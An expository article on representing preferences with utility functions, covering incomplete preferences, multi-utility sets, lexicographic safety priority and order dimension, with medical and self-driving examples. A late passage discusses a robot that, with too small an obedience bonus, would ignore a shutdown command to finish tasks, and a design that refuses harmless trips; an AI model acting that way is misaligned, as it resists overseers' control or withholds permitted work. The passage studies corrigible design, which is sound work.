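# Can utility functions represent complex human preferences in safety-critical decisions?

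## What does it mean for a utility function to represent someone's preferences?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. A planner or a computer program can then choose by calculating the number for each option and taking the highest. Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and preference gradually replaced pleasure as the basic notion. On the modern view, a utility function is a numerical description of a person's preferences, which may or may not be accurate, and the person need not have any number in mind.

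Accuracy matters most in safety-critical decisions, where a bad choice can injure or kill someone. A patient choosing a treatment may have to weigh length of life against quality of life. The designer of a self-driving car has to weigh a pedestrian's risk against everyone's travel time. Whether one number per option can describe what people want in such cases depends on the structure of their preferences.

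### Rankings, ties and gaps

A person's preference relation is the list of all pairs of options (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y for that person, written x ≽ y. If the list contains x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the person strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y). If it contains both, the two options tie (x ~ y). If it contains neither, they are incomparable.

The relation is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. It is complete if it ranks every pair of options, allowing ties.

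Suppose a patient with a serious disease can choose from three treatments. The last column gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the patient can manage daily life.

| Treatment | Months of life | Functioning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 70 |

B offers a longer life and better functioning than C, so a patient who wants more of each will prefer B. Choosing between A and B is harder because A offers two more years of life but half the functioning. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, describe a very similar choice, between 20 years at 70 per cent quality of life and 15 years at 90 per cent, where a person might have difficulty stating a clear preference.

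Suppose this patient prefers B to C but, after careful thought, doesn't prefer A to either of them, or either of them to A. If the patient's preferences are transitive, A can't be tied with B or with C. If A tied with B, A would be strictly better than C, because B is. If A tied with C, B would be strictly better than A, because B is strictly better than C. The patient denies both conclusions, so A is incomparable with both B and C.

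Clinicians can use the same reasoning to test whether two options tie for a patient. If they do, any improvement to one makes the patient prefer it. B offers six more months and ten more points of functioning than C, but the patient still cannot rank B against A, so A and C do not tie.

Philosophers call this the Small Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it to Leonard Savage in 1954 and to Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. In its best-known form, Joseph Raz compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one.

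The argument depends on transitivity, and Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that it can therefore persuade only someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. One could instead keep completeness and say that the patient's ties are genuine but not transitive. For example, nobody can taste one grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so in a long series of cups, each with one more grain than the last, every cup ties with the next, though the first and last taste quite different. A single utility function with a threshold can describe such a person, with x ≻ y exactly when u(x) − u(y) is larger than some fixed amount δ. It can also describe the patient. If B, A and C have utilities 6, 5 and 4 and δ is 1.5, the patient prefers B to C but has no preference between A and either of them.

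This repair fails, however, if we add a treatment A′ with 54 months at functioning 35, which is worse than A on both measures and which the patient also cannot rank against B or C. The patient prefers A to A′ and B to C, each by more than δ, so u(A) + u(B) must exceed u(A′) + u(C) by more than 2δ. But the patient does not prefer A to C or B to A′, so the same difference can be at most 2δ. No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions. A threshold also suits differences too small to notice, and six months of life is a noticeable difference.

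Other critics accept transitivity but dispute what the patient's hesitation shows. Some think that the patient has a complete ranking but does not know it yet. In that case, one utility function would describe the underlying preference, though not the preference the patient can state today. John Broome and others attribute the hesitation to vagueness in the phrase "at least as good as", which has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Ruth Chang holds that the options are comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". The dispute matters more to moral philosophy than to representation. For example, a single utility function cannot represent Chang's fourth relation, because one number can only be greater than, smaller than or equal to another.

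### One function or several

A utility function u represents a preference relation when, for every pair of options,

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y).

The "only if" is the more demanding half because it means the whole preference relation can be recovered from the numbers. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order is transitive, so any preference relation that a single function represents must be complete and transitive. Therefore, no single function represents the patient's preferences.

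A set of functions can do better. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, gives the general form, for a set U of utility functions:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

This is a multi-utility representation, in which one option ranks at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high on every function. Suppose one function is months of life and the other is functioning. B scores higher than C on both (36 against 30, and 80 against 70), so B ≻ C. A scores higher than B and C on months but lower on functioning, so it is unranked against either. Together, the two functions reproduce the patient's preferences exactly, including the pairs the patient doesn't rank.

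Other pairs of functions give the same result. A weighted sum combines several criteria into one number by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results. One example is "months plus w times functioning". With w = 0.5, treatments A, B and C score 80, 76 and 65. With w = 1.2, they score 108, 132 and 114. B scores higher than C both times, but A moves from first place to last. Unanimity between these two sums therefore again ranks B over C and doesn't rank A against either.

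The two sets give different results for A and a treatment that offers 3 months at functioning 41. With months and functioning as separate functions, the pair is unranked because the other treatment scores one point higher on functioning, although almost any patient would choose A's 60 months. Both weighted sums rank A far higher. They describe a more believable patient, who is unsure of the exchange rate between life and functioning but sure that it lies within limits.

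John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s, conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can state neither a preference nor a tie between two options. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that did not assume completeness. He thought completeness described real life inaccurately and, unlike the other axioms, was hard to accept even as an ideal. One function can still fit an incomplete preference in a weaker sense, by giving x the higher number whenever x ≻ y. The weighted sum with w = 0.5 does this for the patient. But it also places A above B, and someone who saw only the scores could not tell which rankings were the patient's and which the weighting had added.

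Incomplete preferences cannot always be represented by a finite set of utility functions. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the conditions for a representing set to exist are surprisingly weak, unless the set must be finite.

### Numbers that rank and numbers that can be averaged

So far, we have used numbers only to rank options. A second patient can rank all three treatments, with B first, then A, then C. We can represent that ranking with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, or any other three numbers in descending order. A utility function used this way is ordinal, which means the sizes of the gaps between its numbers have no meaning.

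The outcomes of medical and traffic decisions are rarely certain. Decision theorists call an option with an uncertain outcome a lottery and describe it by the probability of each outcome. The obvious way to score a lottery is to average the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which makes the size of the gaps between utilities matter. Suppose the second patient can choose between A for certain and a coin toss between B and C. With the utilities 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 2, the same as A. With 100, 2 and 1, it averages 50.5, far more than A. At most one of these functions can correctly represent the patient's attitude to the gamble.

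Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can represent a person's preferences over all such gambles. Their theorem assumes four axioms, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states in modern notation. Here p, q and r are lotteries, and αp + (1 − α)q is the compound lottery that leads to p with probability α and to q otherwise.

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries. In symbols, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
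- Transitivity: rankings chain together. If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides, with the same probability, leaves the ranking unchanged. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αp + (1 − α)r if and only if q ≽ r.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in the ranking, some mixture of the outer two ties with it. If p ≽ q ≽ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ~ q for some α between 0 and 1.

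Independence means that a patient who prefers B to C also prefers a coin toss between A and B to a coin toss between A and C. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no gain would justify even a tiny chance of them, so it also rules out giving safety strict priority over everything else.

The theorem states that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if a utility function exists whose averages represent them:

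p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o),

where o runs over the outcomes and p(o) is the probability of outcome o under lottery p. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

The continuity axiom also gives a way to measure utility. We assign C a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1, then ask the second patient what chance of getting B, and otherwise C, would be exactly as good as getting A for certain. If the answer is 70 per cent, A has a utility of 0.7. The first patient cannot answer, because no single probability makes the gamble exactly as good as A.

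The unanimity rule also applies to lotteries. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences of a person who meets all the standard axioms except completeness. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high on every function in the set. The proof needs a technical condition on the set of outcomes, which any finite set meets.

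Suppose months and functioning also represent the first patient's preferences over gambles. A lottery with a one-in-four chance of A and a three-in-four chance of B then averages 42 months and functioning of 70. It beats C on months and equals it on functioning, so the patient should prefer it to C, even though they cannot rank A against C. An even chance of A or B averages 48 months and functioning of 60, and the patient cannot rank that lottery against C.

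### Wrong numbers and wrong forms

A utility function can misdescribe a person's preferences because its numbers are wrong or because its form cannot express those preferences. Better numbers would fix the first problem, called a specification error, but no choice of numbers would fix the second, called a representation failure.

The rule "months plus w times functioning" can go wrong in both ways. Suppose a decision aid uses it with w = 0.5 for the second patient, who ranks the options B, A, C. The aid recommends A, which is a specification error because any w between 0.6 and 1 would give the patient's own order. B ranks above A when w is above 0.6, and A ranks above C when w is below 1.

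No weight w reproduces the first patient's preferences. The rule ranks A first when w is below 0.6, second when w is between 0.6 and 1, and last when w is above 1. At exactly 0.6, A ties with B and beats C. At exactly 1, A ties with C and loses to B. Asking the patient more questions would only make the estimate of w more precise, when w has no correct value.

Whether a mismatch counts as a representation failure depends on which form of utility function is meant. A third patient prefers a middle course of 48 months at functioning 60 to both A and B. That option lies halfway between the other two, so every weighted sum gives it the average of their scores and cannot rank it above both. A less rigid single function can represent these preferences by giving the middle course the highest number. But no single function can represent the first patient's preferences, because they have gaps.

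A doctor who sees that a patient cannot rank A against B can discuss what each would be like, involve the family or wait a week. A program that maximises a single utility function cannot represent the missing ranking. It computes a number for each option and picks the larger, so its output looks the same whether the patient had a firm preference or none.

A self-driving car has to commit to braking or swerving in a fraction of a second, acting on preferences that somebody wrote into it, or that it learned from data, long before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the main methods by which AI systems learn what people want, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, assume that a reward or utility function describes it well. Such a function scores each option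 with a single number. The paper calls pairs of options that a person leaves unranked "preferential gaps" and concludes that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences. An approximation may be good enough for a film recommendation, but in a treatment plan it can decide whether a patient gets two more years of life or twice the functioning.

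## When is a single utility function enough?

A single utility function cannot represent the first patient's preferences because they have gaps. The second patient ranks every treatment, so this problem does not arise. A utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, because we can number the options from worst to best and give tied options the same number.

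*Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) shows that a utility function exists even when an endless list of options has no worst member to start from. One way to build it is to give the first option on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The utility of an option is then the total weight of all the options worse than it. If the second patient's treatments appear in the order A, B, C, then C has a utility of 0, A has 1/8 (the weight of C) and B has 5/8 (the weights of A and C). A better option always has a higher utility because, if x ≻ y, every option worse than y is also worse than x, and y's weight counts towards the utility of x but not of y.

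### Options that no list can hold

A set is countable if a list, possibly endless, can include all its members. The set of fractions is countable, but Georg Cantor proved that the set of all numbers between 0 and 1 is not. The distinction matters because months of life and the probability of a crash can take any value in a range.

For sets like these, Fishburn shows that a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if some countable set of options can serve as markers. This means that, counting tied options as one, whenever the person prefers x to y and neither is a marker, there is a marker z with x ≻ z ≻ y. For ordinary numbers, the fractions can be the markers, because there is a fraction between any two numbers. The proof first assigns utilities to the markers, then gives every other option a utility in the gap between those of the markers below it and those of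 the markers above it.

Fishburn concedes that this condition has no simple, intuitive meaning. The economist Gérard Debreu published a theorem in 1954 that uses a more natural condition. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) calls this theorem the most prominent result of its kind. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity here means that if a person prefers x to y, they still do after a small enough change to either. (The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of the same name concerns mixtures of lotteries.) If the options also form one connected range, and a countable set of them comes arbitrarily close to all the rest, a continuous utility function exists. Treatments described by months and functioning meet both conditions on the options.

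For example, suppose a patient wants more months and more functioning. We can draw a straight line from a treatment with 0 months at functioning 0 to one with 120 months at functioning 100. The bottom of the line is worse than treatment A (60 months at functioning 40) and the top is better. If the patient's preferences are continuous, some point in between is exactly as good to the patient as A. If that point is 45 per cent of the way up, at 54 months and functioning 45, we can set A's utility to 0.45. We can find the utility of every other treatment in the same way.

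Now suppose the patient gives months strict priority, so that functioning matters only when two treatments give the same number of months. Every point on the line with fewer than 60 months is worse than A. The point with exactly 60 months has functioning 50, so it is better than A, and every point with more months is also better, so no point on the line ties with A.

### Why strict priority has no utility function

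The failure of one method, the line, does not prove that every method fails, but the following argument does. Each trip in a self-driving car has a safety s, which is the probability of arriving without a serious crash, and a comfort c, both from 0 to 1. The passenger gives safety strict priority over comfort. Suppose some utility function u represents these preferences.

1. At any level of safety s, the passenger prefers full comfort to none, so u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0). The numbers from u(s, 0) to u(s, 1) form an interval on the number line that belongs to s.
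2. At any higher level of safety t, the passenger prefers even the least comfortable trip to the most comfortable trip at s. So u(t, 0) is greater than u(s, 1), and the whole interval for t lies above the interval for s. No two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Choose one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, every level of safety gets a different fraction.
4. A list can include all the fractions, so it could also include all the levels of safety. Cantor proved that no such list exists, so u cannot exist either.

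The argument doesn't depend on u being smooth, simple or easy to compute, so a more flexible function, such as a larger neural network, would not help. It also uses only two levels of comfort, so it holds even if the second criterion is a yes-or-no question, as long as the first varies continuously.

Strict priority can arise even with one measurement. In Fishburn's example, a person ranks numbers by their distance from zero and breaks ties by sign. Similarly, a patient might want blood sugar as close as possible to a target and, at equal distances, prefer being above it to being below. A utility function would then have to give each distance its own interval on the number line, and the earlier proof applies.

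Rounding lets a single utility function give safety strict priority over comfort. If the car's computer records safety in steps of one in a million and comfort in whole points from 0 to 100, the formula "101 times the number of safety steps, plus comfort" reproduces strict priority exactly, because one extra step of safety adds 101 and comfort can add at most 100. Digital computers store only finitely many values, so a program can always rank its recorded options with one number.

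We cannot average these numbers. Suppose a trip can end in a crash, an uncomfortable arrival or a comfortable one. If arrival counts as one step of safety, the formula gives these outcomes 0, 101 and 201. A 99 per cent chance of a comfortable arrival and a 1 per cent chance of a crash average 198.99, while a certain but uncomfortable arrival scores 101. A planner that maximised the average would therefore risk the crash, although the passenger puts safety first.

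### Utilities with more than one layer

Averaging works only if preferences over lotteries satisfy some form of continuity. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) compares three versions of the continuity axiom, any of which can be used in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what happens without the continuity axiom. If a person's preferences satisfy the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence), each outcome has an ordered list of utilities. Of two lotteries, the person prefers the one with the higher average first utility. If those averages are exactly equal, we compare the average second utilities, and so on down the list.

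*Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) illustrates the method with a gambler who prefers whichever gamble has the higher average payout and, when the averages are equal, whichever has the smaller spread. The two layers for a payout of x are x and −x². For a certain $50, they are 50 and −2,500. A coin toss between nothing and $100 averages 50 and −5,000, so the gambler takes the $50. If the prize rises to $101, the first layer for the toss averages 50.5, and the gambler takes the toss however much they dislike the spread.

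The number of layers depends on the outcomes. Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite number of layers and no further condition. This is right when there are finitely many outcomes, since n outcomes never need more than n − 1 layers. But as Nakamura explains, Hausner's axioms alone allow infinitely many layers. For example, a patient might care above all about surviving the first day, then about surviving the second, and so on. These preferences need at most 100 layers if nobody can live beyond 100 days, but infinitely many if lifespan has no upper limit.

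To guarantee a finite number of layers in general, we need another axiom. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the layers from a hierarchy among preferences, while Nakamura states a condition directly in terms of what the person prefers. Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z, and also prefers every mixture of x and z to y, however small the chance of x. Then the step from y up to x must matter infinitely more to them than the step from z up to y. Nakamura's axiom allows at most n − 1 such drops in importance in a row, which limits the number of layers to n.

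An option can also keep a single utility if the number system includes infinitely small quantities, as in Pedersen and Alexander's *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). If h is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, a trip with safety s and comfort c can have the utility s + ch. Comfort then matters only when two trips are equally safe. Pedersen and Alexander prove that complete preferences over gambles have a utility of this general kind if those preferences meet a consistency requirement modelled on Bruno de Finetti's theory of probability. The result shows that the difficulty comes from using only ordinary numbers. In practice, though, a program would store s and c separately, which amounts to using two layers.

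### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem does not reveal how many layers a particular person's preferences need. Shakerinava and colleagues looked for a simple condition that leads to exactly two. They single out one catastrophic outcome, o†, and call any lottery that cannot lead to it safe. Their Safety First axiom states that for all safe lotteries p and q, and every probability ε greater than zero,

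εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

In words, any option with some chance of catastrophe is worse than any option with none, however good its other outcomes are. If o† is a fatal crash, the worst trip with no chance of a fatal crash is better than the most comfortable trip with a one-in-a-billion chance of one.

This axiom conflicts with continuity. Let p be a comfortable safe trip and q an uncomfortable safe trip, so that p ≻ q ≻ o†. Continuity requires some probability α at which a mixture of p (with probability α) and o† (with probability 1 − α) is exactly as good as q. But any α below 1, even 0.999999, leaves some chance of a crash, which makes the mixture worse than q. At α = 1 the mixture is p, which is better than q, so no α makes the two equally good.

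Shakerinava and colleagues keep completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, and keep continuity for the safe ones. They also assume that at least two safe outcomes differ in value. Together with Safety First, these conditions hold if and only if the person's preferences have a two-layer utility in which

- each safe outcome o has the utility (0, u(o)), where u is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes
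- the catastrophe has the utility (−1, 0).

The average of the first layer is minus the probability of catastrophe. A trip with a comfort score of 80 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash averages (−0.001, 79.92), while a safe trip with a comfort score of 10 averages (0, 10). The safe trip ranks higher because its first-layer average is higher, and the second layer is not compared.

### Would a very large penalty do instead?

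Engineers often handle safety with a single function that subtracts a large penalty for harm. Suppose each completed task adds 1 and a catastrophe subtracts 1,000,000. A system that maximises this function will choose 1,000,001 completed tasks and a certain catastrophe over doing nothing. It will also take small risks that add up. If each task has a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected penalty per task is 0.5, which is less than the benefit of 1. The system will therefore do every task, and over two million tasks we should expect one catastrophe. If the penalty is a billion, more than a billion completed tasks will still outweigh a certain catastrophe.

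Whether this is a fault depends on whose preferences the function is meant to represent. If someone would accept a small risk for a large enough benefit, a penalty of some size may fit their preferences, and choosing the wrong size would be a specification error. If someone gives safety strict priority over benefits that have no upper limit, no penalty fits their preferences, so using any penalty is a representation failure.

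A penalty can reproduce strict priority if the problem has known limits. Suppose total benefits never exceed 100, and any two options have either equal risks or risks that differ by at least one in a million. Any penalty above 100 million then gives the same ranking as strict priority, because even the smallest difference in risk lowers the score by more than all the benefits combined could raise it. A system that takes on new tasks for years has no such limits. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the system's environment is known and fixed.

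In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a similar problem, in which a robot should do useful work but always obey a command to shut down. Its utility is the value of its tasks plus a bonus, γ, for obeying. Suppose each task is worth between 0 and 10. A bonus of 25 is more than the 20 the robot could gain by ignoring the command and completing two tasks, but less than the 30 it could gain by completing three. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, and the designer may not know that number in advance.

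Making the bonus infinite solves this problem, but every obedient action would then have infinite utility, so the robot could not distinguish a job done well from one done badly. A large enough finite bonus causes the same problem on a computer. Double-precision arithmetic, the standard format for decimal numbers, rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶, so a task worth 1 disappears when added to a bonus of that size. Benavoli and colleagues propose a two-layer utility, with obedience in the first layer and the tasks in the second. No number of tasks can then outweigh the command, and the robot can still compare one task with another.

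### The car that never leaves the garage

Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a car that gives safety strict priority will never leave the garage if staying there carries no such risk. Benavoli and colleagues raise this objection to strict priority themselves, using the example of a robot that refuses to drive out for a coffee because the trip might break the rule "do not kill".

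Staying put can also be dangerous, for instance when a passenger needs to get to a hospital. The car would then set off, but it would drive there in the safest possible way, however long that took. It would choose a three-hour route with a crash risk of 0.99 in ten million over a ten-minute route with a risk of 1.00 in ten million. Two routes almost never have exactly the same risk, so the second layer would almost never affect the choice. Nobody can estimate crash risks that precisely either, so an error in the last decimal place could decide the route.

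This objection is serious because it challenges the preference itself. The proof shows that no single utility function can represent strict priority, but that matters little in practice if hardly anyone wants a car to follow strict priority. People who drive to a café for a coffee accept a small risk of death for a small benefit, and a finite penalty might describe their preferences well. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority is appropriate only when one goal cannot be traded off against another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

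One answer is to use strict priority only where small differences do not arise. In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) argue that strict priority is unreasonable mainly when a tiny disadvantage on the first criterion outweighs a huge advantage on the second. One of their harmless cases is choosing a smartphone, since models that differ in price or storage usually differ noticeably. A medical example might be choosing between two drugs when only one would give the patient a severe allergic reaction. Crash risk, however, changes gradually with speed, so small differences in risk are unavoidable when driving.

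Other replies change the rule so that a small difference in risk no longer settles the choice by itself. To compare them, suppose a car can make a trip at three speeds.

| Speed | Fatal crashes per million trips | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 5 |
| Fast | 1.8 | 10 |

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a threshold in 1969. Under this rule, safety decides between two options only if their risks differ by more than a set amount, and otherwise the second criterion decides. With a threshold of 1 crash per million trips, medium beats slow and fast beats medium, because both differences are 0.8. But slow beats fast, because that difference is 1.6. These preferences are circular, or intransitive, so neither a single utility function nor a set of them can represent them. Tversky found such circles in people's choices between gambles, though Goswami and colleagues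 report that later experiments have not conclusively supported this finding.

In a second method, which Shakerinava and colleagues trace to Wray and others in 2015, the car finds the lowest available risk, keeps every option whose risk is within a set slack of it, and picks the fastest of those. With a slack of 1, it keeps slow and medium and chooses medium. This avoids cycles, but the choice depends on options the car does not take. If roadworks rule out slow, the lowest available risk rises to 1.0, which brings fast within the slack, and the car switches from medium to fast. No fixed ranking of the three speeds would lead to both choices.

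A third method sets a fixed limit on risk. With a limit of 1.5 crashes per million trips, the car rejects fast and chooses medium. But if it can choose its speed at random before each trip, it can drive fast 81.25 per cent of the time and slowly otherwise. Its average risk is then exactly 1.5, and it saves 8.125 minutes on average, which is better than medium. The car obeys the limit even though it usually drives at a speed it could not choose for every trip. Shakerinava and colleagues note that planning with limits of this kind can require random choices and violates both independence and continuity, whereas strict priority violates only continuity. The limit also treats all risks below it alike, so the car would accept any of them to save a few seconds, while a limit of zero would again stop the car from driving at all.

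We could instead sort risks into bands and give priority to the lower band. Preferences would remain complete and transitive, and with a finite number of bands, a single utility function can rank the options. However, the boundary between bands is arbitrary. If the first band covers risks below 1.0, medium falls just outside it and ranks below slow, but at a risk of 0.99 it would rank above slow.

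Benavoli and colleagues instead keep strict priority for commands whose meaning is clear. "Shut down when told" is much clearer than "Do not kill", which is hard to apply when every action has uncertain effects. Designers can also prepare for the consequences of a shutdown. When an aircraft's autopilot switches off, for example, a qualified pilot is there to take over. If no human can take over, the system needs another way to reach a safe state.

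This works because the model treats obedience as all-or-nothing. If the robot instead tried to maximise the probability of obeying, the original problem would return. It might refuse to fetch coffee because the trip would slightly increase the chance of missing a command. The approach also leaves crash risk in the second layer, along with journey time and comfort, so someone still has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth.

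## When can a finite set of utility functions do what one cannot?

No single function can represent the first patient's preferences, but two together can, one for months of life and one for functioning. Other preferences require more than two functions, and some require infinitely many. The theory is simplest when the outcome of each option is certain, because then only the order of each function's values matters.

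### Counting complete rankings

Each of the patient's two functions ranks all three treatments. The order is A, B, C by months and B, C, A by functioning. Only B and C are in the same order in both rankings, and the patient's only preference is for B over C.

In 1941 the mathematicians Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved that every partial ranking consists of the comparisons on which some set of complete rankings agree. The smallest number of complete rankings needed is called the order dimension. For the first patient it is 2, since a single complete ranking would leave no pair of options unranked. *A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings* (Candeal, 2023) traces how economists later took up the idea. Donaldson and Weymark extended the theorem to rankings with ties in 1998, and Sprumont studied the case of exactly two rankings in 2001.

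Transitivity is enough for a set of utility functions to represent a preference, if the set can be as large as we like. *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) credits this result to Evren and Ok. One such set has a function for each option z, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that gives 1 to y also gives 1 to x, so x never scores lower than y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. Since the set has one function per option, a menu of ten treatments never needs more than ten functions.

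With infinitely many options, this method produces infinitely many functions, which no program can check one by one. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) shows that a finite set exists if the preferences are "not too incomplete" and some mild continuity conditions hold. *Maximal Elements of Preferences on Compact Spaces from Optimization of One-Way Utilities* (Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon, 2026) restates "not too incomplete" to mean that every infinite collection of options must include at least two that are ranked against each other.

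Ok's condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the first patient considers every treatment whose months and functioning add up to 100. There are infinitely many such treatments, and the patient cannot rank any two of them, but months and functioning still represent the patient's preferences exactly.

Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. If we count tied options as one, a finite set of utility functions exists exactly when

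- finitely many complete rankings agree on the pairs the person ranks, and on no others
- the rankings are separable, which means that some countable set of options can serve as markers for them.

The markers work much as they do for a single utility function. Whenever one of the rankings puts y above x, at least one of the rankings must have two different markers in the stretch from x up to y, counting x and y themselves. Every option must also be at least as good as some marker. If all the options can be listed, they can all be markers, so only the first condition matters.

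The two markers can come from a different ranking than the one that put y above x, as the first patient's preferences show. If months and functioning can take any value in a range, two complete rankings together reproduce these preferences. One gives months strict priority over functioning, and the other does the reverse. The earlier proof about strict priority shows that neither ranking has a utility function. But when two treatments offer the same months and different functioning, the ranking that puts functioning first has markers between them.

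### Six treatments that need three functions

Candeal proved that two functions are always enough for up to five options. Two may not be enough for six. The standard example is abstract, but it fits a patient with three symptoms: pain (P), nausea (N) and fatigue (F). Three treatments each relieve a different symptom, and three others each relieve a different pair of symptoms. The patient prefers a treatment that relieves two symptoms to one that relieves only one of those two, and does not rank any other pair of treatments.

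For instance, the patient prefers PN to P and to N, but cannot rank PN against F. The three functions below, with values from Candeal, represent these preferences. A treatment's value under each function is the number of treatments below it in one of three complete rankings.

| Treatment | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 3 | 0 |
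| PN | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| PF | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| NF | 2 | 5 | 5 |

PN scores higher than P and N on all three functions, as it should. It scores higher than F on the first and third functions but lower on the second, so PN and F are unranked. P and NF are also unranked because only the first function puts P above NF, and N and PF are unranked because only the third puts N above PF.

Two functions cannot do this. The patient does not consider NF at least as good as P, so some function must give P a higher number than NF. Likewise, some function must put N above PF, and some function must put F above PN. Suppose one function u did the first two of these jobs. The patient prefers NF to N and PF to P, so u could not put N above NF or P above PF. We would then have

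u(P) > u(NF) ≥ u(N) > u(PF) ≥ u(P),

which makes u(P) greater than itself. The same argument rules out any other two jobs, so each job needs its own function.

The values in the table are one possible solution. A simpler set has one function for each symptom, and each function assigns 1 to the treatments that relieve that symptom and 0 to the others.

### From three pairs to infinitely many

We can extend the example to any number of symptoms, n. For each symptom, one treatment relieves only that symptom and a second treatment relieves all the others. The second treatment is better than every single-symptom treatment except the one it is paired with, and the patient ranks no other two treatments against each other.

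For each of the n single-symptom treatments, some function must rank it above its partner, and the argument about u(P) shows that no single function can do this for two of them. So at least n functions are necessary, and one per symptom is enough. With ten symptoms, a menu of 20 treatments requires ten functions.

If there are infinitely many pairs, no finite set of functions works, because any set of k functions already fails on the first k + 1 pairs. Candeal gives this infinite version, adapted from work by Pedro Hack and colleagues. The problem arises even though all the options can be put on one list, whereas strict priority causes a problem only when there are too many options to list. An infinite set of functions, one for each pair, does represent the preferences.

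### When rankings and functions come apart

*Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (Hack, 2023) compares a preference relation's order dimension with the smallest number of utility functions that can represent it. The two are equal when the set of options is countable, but otherwise the order dimension can be much smaller. For example, strict priority of safety over comfort is a complete ranking, so its order dimension is 1, but Hack shows that representing it takes uncountably many utility functions.

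We might try to close this gap by counting only complete rankings that have utility functions. Hack calls the resulting number the Debreu dimension and shows that it can be too large. Suppose a patient wants a longer life and treatment at home. They prefer a treatment that is better in one respect and no worse in the other, but cannot rank more months in hospital against fewer months at home. Two functions represent these preferences. One gives the number of months, and the other gives 1 for home and 0 for hospital.

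But no finite number of complete rankings, each without ties and with its own utility function, can do so. For every number of months m, one of the rankings would have to place every hospital treatment longer than m months, however slightly, above m months at home. With finitely many rankings, one of them would have to do this for uncountably many values of m. Its utility function would then need a separate interval on the number line for each of those values, running from the utility of m months in hospital to the utility of m months at home, and the number line cannot hold uncountably many such intervals.

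The two-function solution works because it allows ties. The home function gives one month at home the same score as 60 months at home, so a program that maximised it alone might choose the shorter life. Alcantud and colleagues show that this weakness is often unavoidable. If the options form one connected range and the preferences are incomplete, any finite set of continuous functions that represents those preferences must include at least one that sometimes gives two options the same score even though the patient prefers one of them.

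### The difficulty of finding the smallest set

Suppose we know which pairs of options a person ranks and want the fewest utility functions that represent those preferences. A computer can quickly check whether two complete rankings are enough. In 1982 Mihalis Yannakakis proved that checking whether three, or any larger fixed number, are enough is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large menu, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

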